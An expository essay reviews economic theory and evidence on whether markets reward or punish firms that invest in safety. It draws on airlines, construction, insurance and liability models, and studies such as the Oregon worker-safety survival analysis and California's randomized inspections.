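# Does the market reward or punish firms with strong safety cultures?

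## What does it mean for a market to reward safety?

Firms in dangerous industries differ in how much care they take, and economists have long asked whether careful firms do better or worse than their rivals. Most of the evidence comes from older industries such as airlines, chemicals, mining and medicines. The question now also matters for companies building frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), which must pay for precautions while competing for customers and investors.

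The question is hard because care costs money every year, while its benefit is an accident that does not happen. Savage's *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* lists what an airline can buy to be safer: better pilots, more training for them, schedules that limit fatigue, extra safety equipment and proper maintenance. The airline pays for these whether or not it has a crash, but the costs of a crash (a wrecked aircraft, compensation, higher insurance premiums, passengers who stay away) arise only if there is one. In a year without a crash, a careless airline's accounts may therefore look better than a careful airline's. Over a longer period the comparison can reverse, depending on how likely and how large the losses are and who pays for them.

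A market could reward safety in several ways. A careful firm might charge higher prices, win more customers, pay less for insurance or stay in business longer than its competitors. These rewards need not occur together. For example, a firm's share price can drop after an accident even if it loses no sales.

### Market selection and adaptation

Market selection is the process by which some firms grow while others shrink or close, making the growing firms' practices more common in the industry. In the classic statement of this idea, *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that firms survive by making a profit, whatever their motives or reasoning, and need only do better than their actual competitors. If wages rise and every employer ignores the change, firms that happen to use little labour will have lower costs than the rest, so more of them will survive. The average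 firm will then use less labour, even though no firm has changed how much it uses.

Adaptation is the other route, in which existing firms change their own behaviour, for example by copying a successful rival. In a made-up example, two mining firms employ the same number of people. Each year one injures 2 in every 100 workers and the other injures 6, so the industry average is 4. If the safer firm grows until it employs three quarters of the miners, the average falls to 3 by selection alone. If the firms stay the same size and the more dangerous one cuts its rate from 6 to 4, the average also falls to 3, but by adaptation. Data on individual firms is needed to distinguish the two, because the industry average is the same in both cases.

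Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter built a fuller theory on this base in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). In their account, a firm has a set of capabilities and decision rules and searches for better ones, and the most profitable firms tend to drive the others out. Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, credits earlier field research, which found that companies mostly made operating decisions through standard procedures and local problem-solving rather than a new calculation each time. Safety practices fit this theory well because many of them are habits, such as who may stop a production line or what happens to someone who reports a near miss. Competition can spread or remove these habits without anyone having judged them on their merits.

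None of this guarantees that selection favours the right habits. Milton Friedman had argued that competition would produce profit-maximising behaviour whatever went on inside firms. In Winter's early models, this depended on assumptions Friedman had not mentioned. Alchian thought that the more uncertain the world, the more often profits would go to the "venturesome and lucky" rather than the careful. He borrowed an illustration from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops once the winner of the first toss has lost the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs will still be playing. Similarly, when accidents are rare, a firm that has been profitable for thirty years may be careful, or it may be careless and lucky.

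Selection also looks weak in practice, even for productivity, where one might expect it to be strong. In *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015) broke down productivity growth from 2000 to 2007 among 36,144 manufacturers in France, Germany, the UK and the US, much as in the mining example. Shifts of employment between firms accounted for 10% of the growth in the median French industry, 9% in the US, 6% in the UK and slightly less than zero in Germany. The rest came from changes inside firms. Their data could not distinguish firms that closed from firms with missing figures, so evidence on closures has to come from elsewhere. Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri studied newly founded US firms and found that the more productive ones survived more often, that relative profitability made no significant difference, and that such advantages explained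 only a modest part of which firms closed.

If selection acts this weakly on productivity, which affects costs every day, it probably doesn't act quickly on precautions against rare events. Adaptation seems the more likely channel. This is an inference from evidence about productivity, not safety, though, and a single disaster can put a firm out of business, which mediocre productivity seldom does.

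### Culture, spending and record

Safety culture means the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats hazards, especially when safety requires time or money. It differs from safety spending, which is what the organisation pays for training, equipment, maintenance and staff, and from the safety record, which is the accidents, injuries or failures that occur. The record reflects luck as well as care.

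Spending is the easiest of these to measure, but it can mislead. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991), a review of research on US airlines, describes a study of the maintenance histories of 42 jet engines at seven carriers. After the US government deregulated air travel in 1978, the engines went longer between workshop visits but were no more likely to shut down. Anyone measuring safety by workshop visits would have recorded a decline, when the airlines may just have become more efficient at maintenance.

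Culture is harder to observe. Britain's workplace regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, gives it behavioural, corporate and psychological dimensions, according to *A Safety Climate Framework for Improving Health and Safety*, a study of Indonesian construction. Researchers mostly measure something narrower called safety climate, which is how employees perceive their organisation's safety policies, procedures and practices. They hand out questionnaires and combine the answers for a team, site or company. *A descriptive analysis of the Fire service Organizational Culture of Safety* surveyed 9,078 firefighters online and combined their answers into results for 89 fire departments. Researchers still have little consensus on the best way to measure climate, including whether every industry should get the same questions, according to *Safety Climate and Safety Outcomes* (2019).

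The answers to safety climate questionnaires predict accidents somewhat. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) pooled studies that had measured climate first and counted injuries afterwards. Across 11 samples, covering about 450 work groups and organisations, the correlation was −0.24 after a correction for imprecise questionnaires (zero would mean no relation, and −1 a perfect negative one). Squaring that number gives the share of the variation in injuries associated with climate, about 6%. Questions about managers' commitment to safety predicted injuries better, with a correlation of −0.30, or 9% of the variation. Results varied widely between settings. The link also weakened as researchers counted injuries over longer periods, perhaps because the climate had changed by then.

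*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) compares group safety climate with other possible causes of accidents and injuries, including workers' knowledge, motivation and personality. Group climate had the strongest association with accidents and injuries. The paper also separates safe behaviour, such as wearing protective equipment, from results such as accidents, which are harder to predict because they are infrequent and unevenly spread.

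Six per cent is a decent result for a questionnaire, but it is far too little to predict which of two firms will have the next accident. These studies also count injuries to workers, many of them minor. It is still unclear whether answers to the same questions would help predict an explosion or a plane crash.

### Who suffers the harm, and how often

How a market responds to an accident depends a good deal on who it harms. Customers can buy elsewhere. Workers can leave, or ask for more pay to stay. Third parties, such as people who live beside a chemical plant, may buy nothing from the firm, so they depend on courts, regulators and public opinion.

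The size and frequency of losses also matter. Small, frequent losses show up in a firm's own accounts, and managers and insurers can learn from them. A firm may never have had a rare, large loss, and when one happens it may exceed everything the firm owns.

| Victims | Small and frequent | Rare and large |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | A medicine that makes some patients dizzy | An airliner crash |
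| Workers | Cut hands in a factory | An explosion in a coal mine |
| Third parties | Fumes that irritate a plant's neighbours | A toxic cloud over a town |

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) uses a similar grid, which separates accidents involving the product from all others, and routine losses from catastrophic ones. Trout argues that market forces help to discipline firms over product accidents and small risks, and do so least for catastrophes that do not involve the product, such as a toxic cloud over a town.

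An accident can fall into more than one of these categories. A plane crash, for example, kills passengers and crew and sometimes people on the ground. If travellers then avoid the airline, they are responding to a danger to themselves, so their reaction is not good evidence that they would also avoid a firm whose accidents harmed only people who were neither its customers nor its workers.

### How an event study works

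Much of the research on large accidents relies on event studies. An event study estimates what an event cost a firm's owners by comparing its share price with what the market's movement would predict. The reasoning is that a share price reflects the future profits investors expect, discounted to the present, so that a sudden move on bad news reveals a change in that expectation. The researcher chooses a window, usually one day or a few days after the news, and calculates:

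abnormal return = actual return − return predicted from the market

Multiplying the abnormal return by the firm's market value before the event gives the loss in money. Averaging over many accidents reduces the noise from unrelated news.

A case in Rose's review shows how an abnormal return is calculated and how easily the calculation can mislead. On 19 July 1989 a DC-10 airliner crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, after the stock market had closed. The next day shares in its manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, fell 0.9% while the market fell 0.7%. If the shares normally moved one for one with the market, the abnormal return was −0.2%, which is close to zero. But the shares had already lost nearly 7% on 19 July, probably because the company had announced unexpectedly large quarterly losses that day. A study that measured returns from one day earlier would have wrongly attributed that fall to the crash.

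Even a well-chosen window doesn't show why the share price moved. Investors may expect customers to leave, or they may expect lawsuits, higher insurance premiums or a regulator grounding the fleet. The method works only for firms with traded shares, and it measures punishment after a failure, not reward for the years without one.

### Rare accidents, missing injuries and reverse causation

Large accidents are too rare to rank firms by. Suppose ten equally careful airlines each fly enough to expect one accident in five years. By chance alone, three or four will probably have no accident in that time, and two or three will have at least two. A ranking by number of accidents would place the first group above the second, even though all ten are equally careful. Actual accident rates can be just as erratic. Rose reports that World Airlines had two accidents between 1981 and 1985, which came to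 more than 51 per million departures because it flew so little. The next-highest rate in a sample of 35 large US carriers was 12.5. Savage notes that statisticians usually cannot distinguish the safety records of comparable airlines in the same region. So a small study that finds no link between safety and profit is weak evidence that no link exists.

Worker injuries are common enough to count, but the count depends on people reporting them. Beus and colleagues cite a 2009 audit by the US Government Accountability Office, which suggested that up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, for reasons that include fear of discipline and the loss of incentives. Underreporting probably varies between firms, so a firm that welcomes reports could record more injuries than one that punishes them, and look worse as a result. Surveying workers directly can miss injuries too.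 *Association between safety climate, safety participation, safety compliance, and occupational injuries*, a study of building workers in Ethiopia, reports that its survey missed people who were absent from work, some possibly because of an injury.

If safe firms turn out to be profitable, safety may be the cause, but good management may equally explain both, or profit may have paid for the safety. Rose's research on US carriers, for instance, linked higher profits in one year to fewer accidents in the next.

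Culture surveys have the same problem. When Beus and colleagues pooled studies that counted injuries first and surveyed work groups afterwards, the correlation between injuries and safety climate was −0.29, a little stronger than the −0.24 in studies that measured climate first. People who have seen colleagues get hurt think less of their employer's safety practices, so a survey taken after an accident partly measures the effect of the accident. A convincing study would measure a firm's care for safety before its profit, preferably where that care had changed for a reason unrelated to the firm's performance, such as a new legal requirement or a randomly assigned inspection.

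## When should safety pay, in theory?

A precaution pays for itself when it costs a firm less than the losses it saves that firm. A firm's losses from an accident can be far smaller than the total harm. Economists have found several reasons for this gap, and several ways customers, courts and insurers can narrow it.

### The expected cost of safety

Savage writes an airline's expected safety cost for one flight as

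ESC(S) = e(S) + (1 − S)D

S is the probability that the flight ends without a crash, so 1 − S is the probability of a crash. The term e(S) is what the airline spends on prevention to reach that level of safety, and D is what a typical crash would cost the airline. Each further gain in safety requires more spending than the last, so e(S) rises more and more steeply. Expected crash costs, (1 − S)D, fall in a straight line as S rises. The sum of prevention spending and expected crash costs is therefore U-shaped and is lowest at one level of safety.

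At that level e′(S) = D, where e′(S) is the rate at which prevention spending rises with S, so a tiny increase in safety costs as much as it saves. An airline below this level could spend more on prevention, lower its total costs and become more attractive to passengers, so no sensible airline would stay there. Above this level, each further increase in safety costs more than it saves, and the airline recovers the difference only if passengers notice the extra safety and pay for it.

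Whether extra safety spending pays for itself depends on how much an accident would cost the firm. Suppose two firms each have revenue of 100 a year. The careful one spends 2 more a year on precautions and has a 0.5% annual chance of an accident, compared with 2% for the careless one. Because the extra spending lowers the risk by 1.5 percentage points, it pays for itself if an accident would cost the firm more than 2 ÷ 0.015, or about 133. The precautions would save an average of 3 a year if an accident cost the firm 200, but only 1.5, less than the 2 spent, if it cost 100.

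D leaves out harm to other people that the airline never pays for. Suppose an accident in the example does 1,000 of harm in total. Care then prevents 15 of expected harm a year at a cost of 2, so it is well worth it for society. Whether it is worth it for the airline depends on how much of the 1,000 the airline bears.

### If customers can see the difference

Losing customers is one way a firm can suffer from the harm it causes. In Savage's model, passengers know how safe each airline is but differ in how much they would pay to avoid a crash. A passenger chooses the safer airline if that amount exceeds the difference in fares divided by the difference in crash risk.

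Suppose each firm in the example has 100 customers who pay 1 a year. The careful firm has to charge 1.02 to recover its extra spending. It will keep the customers who value avoiding an accident at more than 0.02 ÷ 0.015, or about 1.33, and lose the rest to its cheaper rival. Both firms may benefit, because they no longer sell the same thing and so compete less on price. In Savage's model, the safer airline earns the larger margin over its costs.

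This works only when the customers are the people at risk, or care about those who are.

### If customers cannot see the difference

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed that a market can fail when only sellers know the quality of what they sell. In his model, used cars range evenly in quality from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every sale could benefit both sides. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart. At a price of 1, owners offer only the cars with quality below 1. These have an average quality of 0.5, so they are worth an average of 0.75 to buyers, who refuse to pay 1. At every other price, the average car on offer is also worth less to buyers than it costs, so nobody sells a car.

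The same reasoning applies to safety. Suppose ten firms sell to customers who know only the industry's average accident risk and would pay a firm 3 more a year if its risk fell from 2% to 0.5%. If one firm spends 2 to cut its risk by that amount, the average falls by a tenth as much, and customers pay every firm 0.3 more. The careful firm earns 0.3 for the 2 it spent, while its nine rivals each gain 0.3 without spending anything. As Akerlof put it, the returns to quality go mainly to the whole group of sellers.

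The resulting race to the bottom has a limit. Savage points out that airlines would cut safety only to the level that minimises their costs, because a crash costs an airline money even if its passengers notice nothing. If an accident would cost either firm in the example 200 in wrecked equipment and compensation, taking care is profitable even though customers can't see it.

Akerlof named guarantees, brand names and licences among the institutions that counteract the effects of uncertainty about quality. A brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate, because they know whose products to avoid next time.

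### Reputation as a bond

The threat of losing customers deters a firm from cutting quality only if the firm profits from keeping them. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, imagined a market with no courts to enforce promises, in which customers discover poor quality after buying and immediately tell everyone else. Even there, cheating is profitable if the price only just covers the cost of good quality. An honest firm earns nothing above its costs at that price, so a firm that cheats keeps the savings from cutting quality and gives up no future profit when its customers leave.

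Honesty therefore requires a price above cost. The extra profit works like a bond that the firm forfeits if it cheats. Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, calculated how large it must be:

p(q) = c(q) + r[c(q) − c(q₀)]

Here p(q) is the price of a product of quality q, c(q) is the cost of making it, c(q₀) is the cost of making the worst quality firms can sell, and r is the interest rate over the time customers take to discover the quality. In the example, care costs 2. If the interest rate is 5% and customers discover carelessness after a year, the careful firm must earn 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 a year above its costs. It could collect 2.1 once by cheating and then lose its reputation, but staying honest and collecting 0.1 every year, starting now, is worth the same amount at that interest rate.

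These profits don't give the careful firm an unusually high return, because it has to build its reputation first. In Shapiro's model, a new firm must sell at the price of the worst quality until customers have seen what it makes. A careful newcomer in the example would lose 2 in its first year and then earn 0.1 a year, an ordinary 5% return. Klein and Leffler noted that firms can also use up the extra profit by spending it on advertising, signs and other things that become worthless if customers leave. Customers who see this spending can infer that the firm has a lot to lose.

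A margin of 0.1 on revenue of 100 is tiny, but it depends on customers discovering quality within a year. Shapiro showed that the margin must be larger when people buy rarely, discover quality late or change their minds slowly. He gave safety features as an example of something hard to judge even after purchase. Savage notes that even a very careless airline may fly for several years before its crash rate visibly rises.

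Suppose customers in the example learn about carelessness only from accidents, and abandon any firm that has one. With a discount rate of r, a firm that earns m a year and has a yearly probability a of losing everything is worth roughly m ÷ (r + a). An honest firm is worth m ÷ 0.055. A firm that secretly cuts its precautions earns 2 more a year but runs a higher risk, so it is worth (m + 2) ÷ 0.07. The honest firm is worth more only if m is above about 7.3, which is over seventy times the margin needed when customers find out within a year.

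Customers would then have to pay 9.3 more a year for care that costs 2. If an accident would do them 1,000 of harm, the lower risk is worth 15 to them, so they should still pay. If it would do them 500 of harm, the lower risk is worth only 7.5, so they are better off buying from the careless firm. Klein and Leffler allowed for this possibility, where the price needed to keep firms honest is more than the better quality is worth to buyers.

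An accident-free record does little to help customers tell a careful firm from a careless one. In the example, the careless firm has an 82% chance of going ten years without an accident, and the careful firm has a 95% chance. A customer who has no idea which firm is which, and sees one go ten years without an accident, should be only 54% confident that it is the careful one. Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, found that good firms can end up with more customers even when people judge quality imperfectly after use, because fewer of their customers leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in others. But the careless firm in the example has no accident in 98 years out of 100, and in those years its customers have no reason to be dissatisfied.

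Reputation also keeps a firm honest only if the firm expects to stay in business. Klein and Leffler noted that if everyone knows when a firm will close, no price is high enough to keep it honest in its last period, so none is high enough in the period before, and so on back to the present. An airline close to bankruptcy is in a similar position, since it can save on maintenance now and leave the cost of a later crash to its creditors and victims. A firm that expects its sales to grow, by contrast, has more to lose by cheating, so a smaller margin will keep it honest.

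Shapiro found that a legal minimum standard can reduce the cost of maintaining a reputation. A higher minimum reduces what a firm saves by dropping to it, so customers can pay a smaller margin for anything better. If the law required half of the careful firm's extra spending, the margin in his formula would fall from 0.1 to 0.05. But some people who wanted a cheaper, worse product can no longer buy it.

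### Firms that cannot pay

Courts can also make firms pay for the harm they cause, but they cannot collect money that a firm does not have. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm. That person loses only $30,000, and so has no more reason to prevent a $100,000 accident than a $30,000 one.

Economists call a person or firm judgment-proof if it could not pay for all the harm it might cause, so that part of the loss falls on others. A large company can be judgment-proof if the possible accident is large enough. Shavell imagined an electric utility with assets of $100 million deciding whether to build a nuclear power station, where an accident could cause billions of dollars of damage. The utility might spend too little on safety. It might also build a station that it would not have built if it had faced the full expected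 losses.

In the running example, suppose an accident does 1,000 of harm but each firm has assets of only 100. Care costs a firm 2 a year and reduces its own expected loss by 1.5, from 2 to 0.5, so the firm is 0.5 a year better off being careless. The result would be the same if the accident did 10,000 of harm, because the firm can't lose more than its 100 of assets.

That calculation assumes strict liability, under which a firm must pay whenever it causes an accident. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took less care than the law requires. A careful firm then owes nothing after an accident, so care saves it the full 2, which is exactly what care costs. Under this rule, a firm with slightly more than 100 in assets would choose to be careful, while under strict liability it would need 133. But a court can apply the rule only if it can determine after the accident how careful the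 firm was.

Insurance could make the firm bear the losses it now escapes, but a judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy it. Full cover would cost the careful firm 5 a year (0.5% of 1,000), and nine tenths of that would pay for harm that would otherwise fall on the victims. The government may therefore have to make insurance compulsory. If insurers then charge risk-based premiums, which depend on each firm's own expected losses, the careless firm will pay 20 a year and the careful firm 5, so spending 2 on care will save 15 in premiums.

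This requires insurers to observe how careful each firm is. If they can't, they have to charge both firms the same premium, which creates moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care when someone else bears the loss. The careless firm still saves its 2 a year and no longer risks even its own assets. In Shavell's model, compulsory full insurance then leads firms to take no care, although most would have taken some without insurance.

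The table shows how much a firm in the example gains from care, depending on who pays for an accident that does 1,000 of harm.

| Who pays | Cost of care per year | Saving to the firm per year | Cheaper choice for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm, in full | 2 | 15 | Care, by 13 |
| The firm, up to assets of 100 (strict liability) | 2 | 1.5 | Carelessness, by 0.5 |
| The firm, up to assets of 100, only if careless (negligence) | 2 | 2 | Neither |
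| An insurer that charges by risk | 2 | 15 | Care, by 13 |
| An insurer that charges everyone the same | 2 | 0 | Carelessness, by 2 |

Another remedy is to require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets. In the example, a minimum of 150 would be enough to make care pay under strict liability. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) warns that such a rule may shut out some firms that ought to be allowed to operate. A small firm might be willing and able to pay for the harm it causes on average, even though it could not pay for its worst possible accident.

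Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, describes two complications. The economist T. Randolph Beard pointed out the first. If an accident would bankrupt a firm, the firm would also lose any money it had saved by spending less on care, so care effectively costs it less than the amount it spends. This hardly matters when accidents are rare. In the example, it lowers the cost of care by about 0.01 a year (a 0.5% chance of losing the 2 spent on care).

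The second complication matters more. Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric noted that an accident which bankrupts a firm also costs the owners its future profits. If those profits are worth 50 today and the firm has assets of 100, such an accident costs the owners 150. That is above the break-even figure of 133, so care pays after all. But firms can also go bankrupt in the ordinary way, through poor trading, and spending on safety can make that more likely. If spending 2 more on safety raised the careful firm's yearly chance of ordinary bankruptcy by 1.5 percentage points, the firm would fail as often as its careless rival. Evans and Gilpatric found that firms take too little care when ordinary bankruptcy is the main danger, and may take too much when accidents are.

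### When careless firms grow faster

All these calculations assume an owner who weighs costs against benefits. Market selection can favor careless firms even if no owner does this, as long as those firms use the money they save on safety to expand.

Suppose an industry contains many small firms, with 100 units of capacity in careful firms and 100 in careless ones. Careful firms stay the same size, while careless firms use the money they save on safety to grow by 2% a year. Every accident destroys the firm that has it, and nobody replaces the lost capacity. Accidents destroy 0.5% of careful capacity and 2% of careless capacity each year, but growth offsets nearly all of the careless firms' losses (1.02 × 0.98 = 0.9996). After ten years, about 99.6 careless units and 95.1 careful units remain, so the careless firms have gained market share despite having roughly four times as many accidents.

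In general, let g be the extra yearly growth of careless firms, and let a₁ and a₀ be the yearly accident risks of careless and careful firms. Careless firms gain share if

(1 + g)(1 − a₁) > 1 − a₀

which rearranges to g > (a₁ − a₀) ÷ (1 − a₁). When accidents are rare, the divisor is close to 1. Carelessness therefore spreads when its growth advantage exceeds the difference in yearly accident risk. In the example the exact threshold is 1.53%, and the careless firms' advantage is 2%. With an advantage of only 1%, careless capacity would have fallen to 90.3 after ten years, and the careful firms would have gained share.

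This rule does not include the harm to victims. The worst an accident can do to a firm is destroy it, however many other people it hurts.

The rule is closely related to the earlier break-even loss of 133. If a unit of capacity costs 1 to build, a saving of 2 lets a firm with 100 units grow by 2%, and an accident destroys capacity worth 100, which is less than 133. If each unit cost 1.5, the same saving would pay for growth of only 1.33%, an accident would destroy capacity worth 150, and careful firms would win on both tests. The two tests can give different results when carelessness brings growth that doesn't come from the money saved. For example, a firm that skips months of testing may reach customers first and gain far more than it saved.

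Selection would be slow. After fifty years the careless firms would have only 56% of the remaining capacity, up from half. Adaptation could work much faster. With one firm of each kind, there is a 78% chance that neither has an accident in ten years. In that case the careless firm will be 22% larger than the careful one, with an equally clean record. A manager comparing the two would have good reason to think the extra precautions were a waste of money.

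### What reverses the result

A careful firm can outcompete its rivals if the customers it protects can see how safe it is. They need to pay it only 2% more, but that is much more to ask of them if they can't check what they are getting and must rely on the firm's reputation.

Losses that the firm bears give it the same incentive to invest in safety, whoever the victims are. For safety to pay in the example, an accident must cost the firm at least 133, in any combination of damages, lost sales and lost future profits. The law can also extend liability to someone with more money, such as a parent company. Shavell noted that this reduces risk to the extent that the other party can control what the firm does.

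Risk-based premiums can work without being very accurate. Once a firm is fully insured, taking care is worthwhile if it lowers the premium by just over 2 a year, although the true reduction in expected harm is 15. An insurer that detected only a seventh of the difference in risk would still give the firm enough reason to take care.

Safety is also more likely to pay when accidents are more frequent but each one does less harm. Suppose accidents were twenty times as likely and a twentieth as harmful, so that the yearly risk was 40% for a careless firm and 10% for a careful one, and each accident did 50 of harm. The expected harm would be the same as before, but a firm with assets of 100 could now pay for an accident in full, and care would save it 15 a year. Customers and insurers would also learn quickly which firm was careful. The careless firm would have less than a 1% chance of going ten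 years without an accident, compared with 35% for the careful one.

Finally, careless firms must not grow too much faster than careful ones. The limit depends on the risk of accidents. If accidents destroyed 20% of careless firms and 5% of careful firms each year, the careless firms would need to grow about 19% a year faster to gain market share. If the risks were 0.2% and 0.05%, an advantage of 0.15% a year would be enough.

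## Do safer workplaces survive longer?

The largest direct test of whether careful firms outlast careless ones looked at worker safety in the US state of Oregon. *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival* (Pagell, Parkinson and colleagues, 2020) followed more than 100,000 organisations there from 1989 to 2014 and found that those with safe workplaces were less likely to survive. Co-author John Gray says most of the team had expected the opposite, because they thought a safe workplace would help a firm attract and keep good staff (Fisher College of Business, *Worker safety negatively relates to organizational survival, study finds*).

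### The Oregon result

The researchers measured safety by disabling claims, which are claims on workers' compensation (insurance that pays for injuries at work) where the worker misses at least three days or will probably have a permanent disability. Counting only serious injuries reduces the problem of underreporting. An organisation counted as surviving for as long as it kept operating, even under a new owner.

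Firms with claims survived up to 56% longer than those without. The effect was strongest among large, old firms. Firms with over 100 employees and some claims outlived claim-free firms of similar size, unless their claims cost more than about $9 million in one quarter. Firms with fewer than 30 employees gained little or nothing from having claims. High claims costs were more likely to shorten the survival of small, young or fast-growing firms.

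Anthony Veltri, another co-author, explains the main result in INFORMS's *New Research Suggests Safe Work Protocols Can Increase the Likelihood the Business Will Fail* (2019). A firm that reduces slack gets more work out of each employee and saves the cost of precautions, but it also has more accidents. He thinks this also hurts the firm in the long run, because workers who have to look after their own safety have less energy for improving its operations.

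Rosbach's *Older, larger companies benefit from not investing in worker safety, study finds* reports that the researchers also concluded that their data refute the idea that improving safety improves profits. That conclusion goes too far, because the study measured survival, which is only loosely related to profit. It also compared firms that differed in their claims and did not observe how a given firm's profits change when it becomes safer.

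### Do claims cause survival, or does survival cause claims?

A firm that stays open longer has more time for someone to get hurt. Imagine an industry of equally careful firms that last 10 years on average and have a claim every 10 years on average, with closures and claims both occurring at random. Half the firms will close without having a claim, after an average of 5 years. The other half will last an average of 15 years. Firms with claims would therefore last three times as long as firms without them, even though claims have no effect on survival.

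Survival models avoid this mistake by taking the firms still open at a given moment and estimating each one's risk of closing next. In the imaginary industry, firms with and without a past claim would then have the same risk. *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival* cites the standard work on these models, including methods for causes that change over time and for firms already open when the data begin. Its $9 million threshold is also a quarterly figure, which implies that the researchers tracked claims over time. So the simplest version of this objection probably fails.

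Firm size is harder to account for. Horwitz and McCall, in *Disabling and Fatal Occupational Claim Rates, Risks, and Costs*, estimated that Oregon construction workers made 3.5 lost-time claims per 100 workers a year between 1990 and 1997. At that rate, a firm with 5 workers has an 84% chance of going a year without a claim, while an equally careful firm with 100 workers has a 3% chance. Large firms also tend to survive longer for reasons unrelated to safety.

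Pagell and colleagues compared firms of similar size and controlled for staff turnover, growth, output per worker, industry and calendar time, although they had to use proxies for some. Two firms can match on all of these and still do different work. For example, one building company may employ 100 roofers, while another subcontracts the roofing and employs 100 surveyors and office staff.

A claim may also be a sign that business is good. In Oregon in 2024, about a third of the 21,749 accepted disabling claims came from workers in their first year on the job, and 9% from workers in their first month (State of Oregon, *Accepted disabling claims by industry (NAICS) and tenure, Oregon 2024*). A firm that is hiring will therefore tend to have more claims than one that has run out of work and may be about to close. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*,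 found the same pattern in US metal mines, where injury rates rise with metal prices. Controlling for growth and turnover should remove part of this effect, but whatever remains will make firms with more claims look more likely to survive.

Injury records do contain some information about how careful a firm is. Cohn, Guo and Wang (2022) found that employers with higher injury rates before the pandemic had more workplace COVID infections in 2020, even when comparing sites within the same firm. Something lasting about how a workplace handles hazards seems to affect both. But the meaning of a clean record depends on the firm's size. It is normal for a firm of five builders to go a year without a claim. A firm of a hundred would go two years without one by luck about once in a thousand times, so a firm that does is probably unusual in some way. It may be exceptionally careful, do little dangerous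 work or discourage its workers from claiming.

### Evidence from Spain, France and American contractors

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication or rebuttal of the Oregon study. The closest to a replication is *Linking occupational accidents and construction firm survival* (Carretero-Gómez, Forteza and Estudillo, 2023), which followed 344 construction firms in Majorca from 2004 to 2010. Contrary to the Oregon study, it found that firms with more accidents were less likely to survive.

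The Majorcan evidence has its own weaknesses. An earlier version by Carretero-Gómez and Forteza Oliver, *The relationship among organizational survival, site risk and accidents in construction sector*, covered 272 firms and reported a simple correlation close to zero between accident rates and survival. Their survival models held each firm's return on assets, sales, and ratio of sales to assets constant. If skimping on safety helps a firm survive by raising its profits, holding profits constant hides that benefit. The years 2004 to 2010 also include the collapse of Spain's building boom, when firms were failing for reasons unrelated to safety.

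The two studies may conflict less than they seem to, because most construction firms are small, and in Oregon too, costly claims tended to harm small firms. A larger Spanish study, of 3,781 construction firms from 2007 to 2017, also found a relationship that changes direction. *The impact of occupational accidents on economic Performance* (Estudillo, Carretero-Gómez and Forteza, 2024) concluded that profitability rises with the accident rate up to a point and then falls.

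French companies of every size earned slightly less when accidents became more frequent. *A proven link between accident rates and companies' economic performance*, published by the French accident-prevention institute INRS, describes the institute's study of 1.98 million companies between 2003 and 2017. When accidents became 10% more frequent, profit was 0.11% lower in the same year, and 0.24% lower in companies with fewer than 20 employees. The institute attributes this to disrupted production, which small firms have fewer spare people and machines to absorb. These losses don't show that prevention saves money, because preventing the accidents might have cost more than the lost profit.

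*Safety Is Good Business, But How Do You Prove It?*, from the construction magazine ENR, reports research by the Construction Safety Research Alliance, which is led from the University of Colorado. Nine months after a fatality, contractors' revenue relative to their assets was 2% lower. ENR puts the loss at about $20 million for the median contractor, which has annual revenue of about $1 billion. That figure assumes the drop lasts a full year. If it lasted only one quarter, the loss would be about $5 million.

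The researchers found no reliable link between deaths and the total value of a firm's shares and debt. Their data came from eight contractors and 34 companies that commission construction work, but the 34 companies had too few deaths for a meaningful financial analysis. The revenue result therefore seems to depend on the eight contractors. *Workplace safety events and firm performance*, an event study of 227 announcements of bad safety news, did find that share prices fell afterwards. Investors may react to the news even if the firm's value later recovers.

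### Inspections at random

All these studies compare firms that chose how much care to take. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) comes closer to an experiment, because California's workplace safety regulator chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection at random from 1996 to 2006. The researchers compared 409 of these firms with 409 uninspected firms from the same industries and regions. They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims rather than firms' own injury logs, because inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs, which can make injuries appear to rise.

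Inspections cut injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%, and the improvement lasted at least five years. Levine (2012), testifying to Congress about the study, reported that 4.4% of the inspected firms had gone out of business by 2006, versus 5.6% of the others. That is about 18 firms compared with 23, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effects on growth were also too small to distinguish from zero.

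| Outcome | Estimated effect of an inspection | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% |
| Payroll | +0.5% | −2.0% to +3.0% |
| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% |

The intervals for sales and survival are both wide enough to include a serious loss. A rough calculation from the two closure rates suggests that inspections could have raised the share of firms closing by nearly 2 percentage points or lowered it by about 4. The random selection was also incomplete, because the researchers did not have the regulator's list of eligible firms and had to find similar uninspected firms themselves. For that reason, the US Department of Labor rated the study's evidence of cause and effect as moderate.

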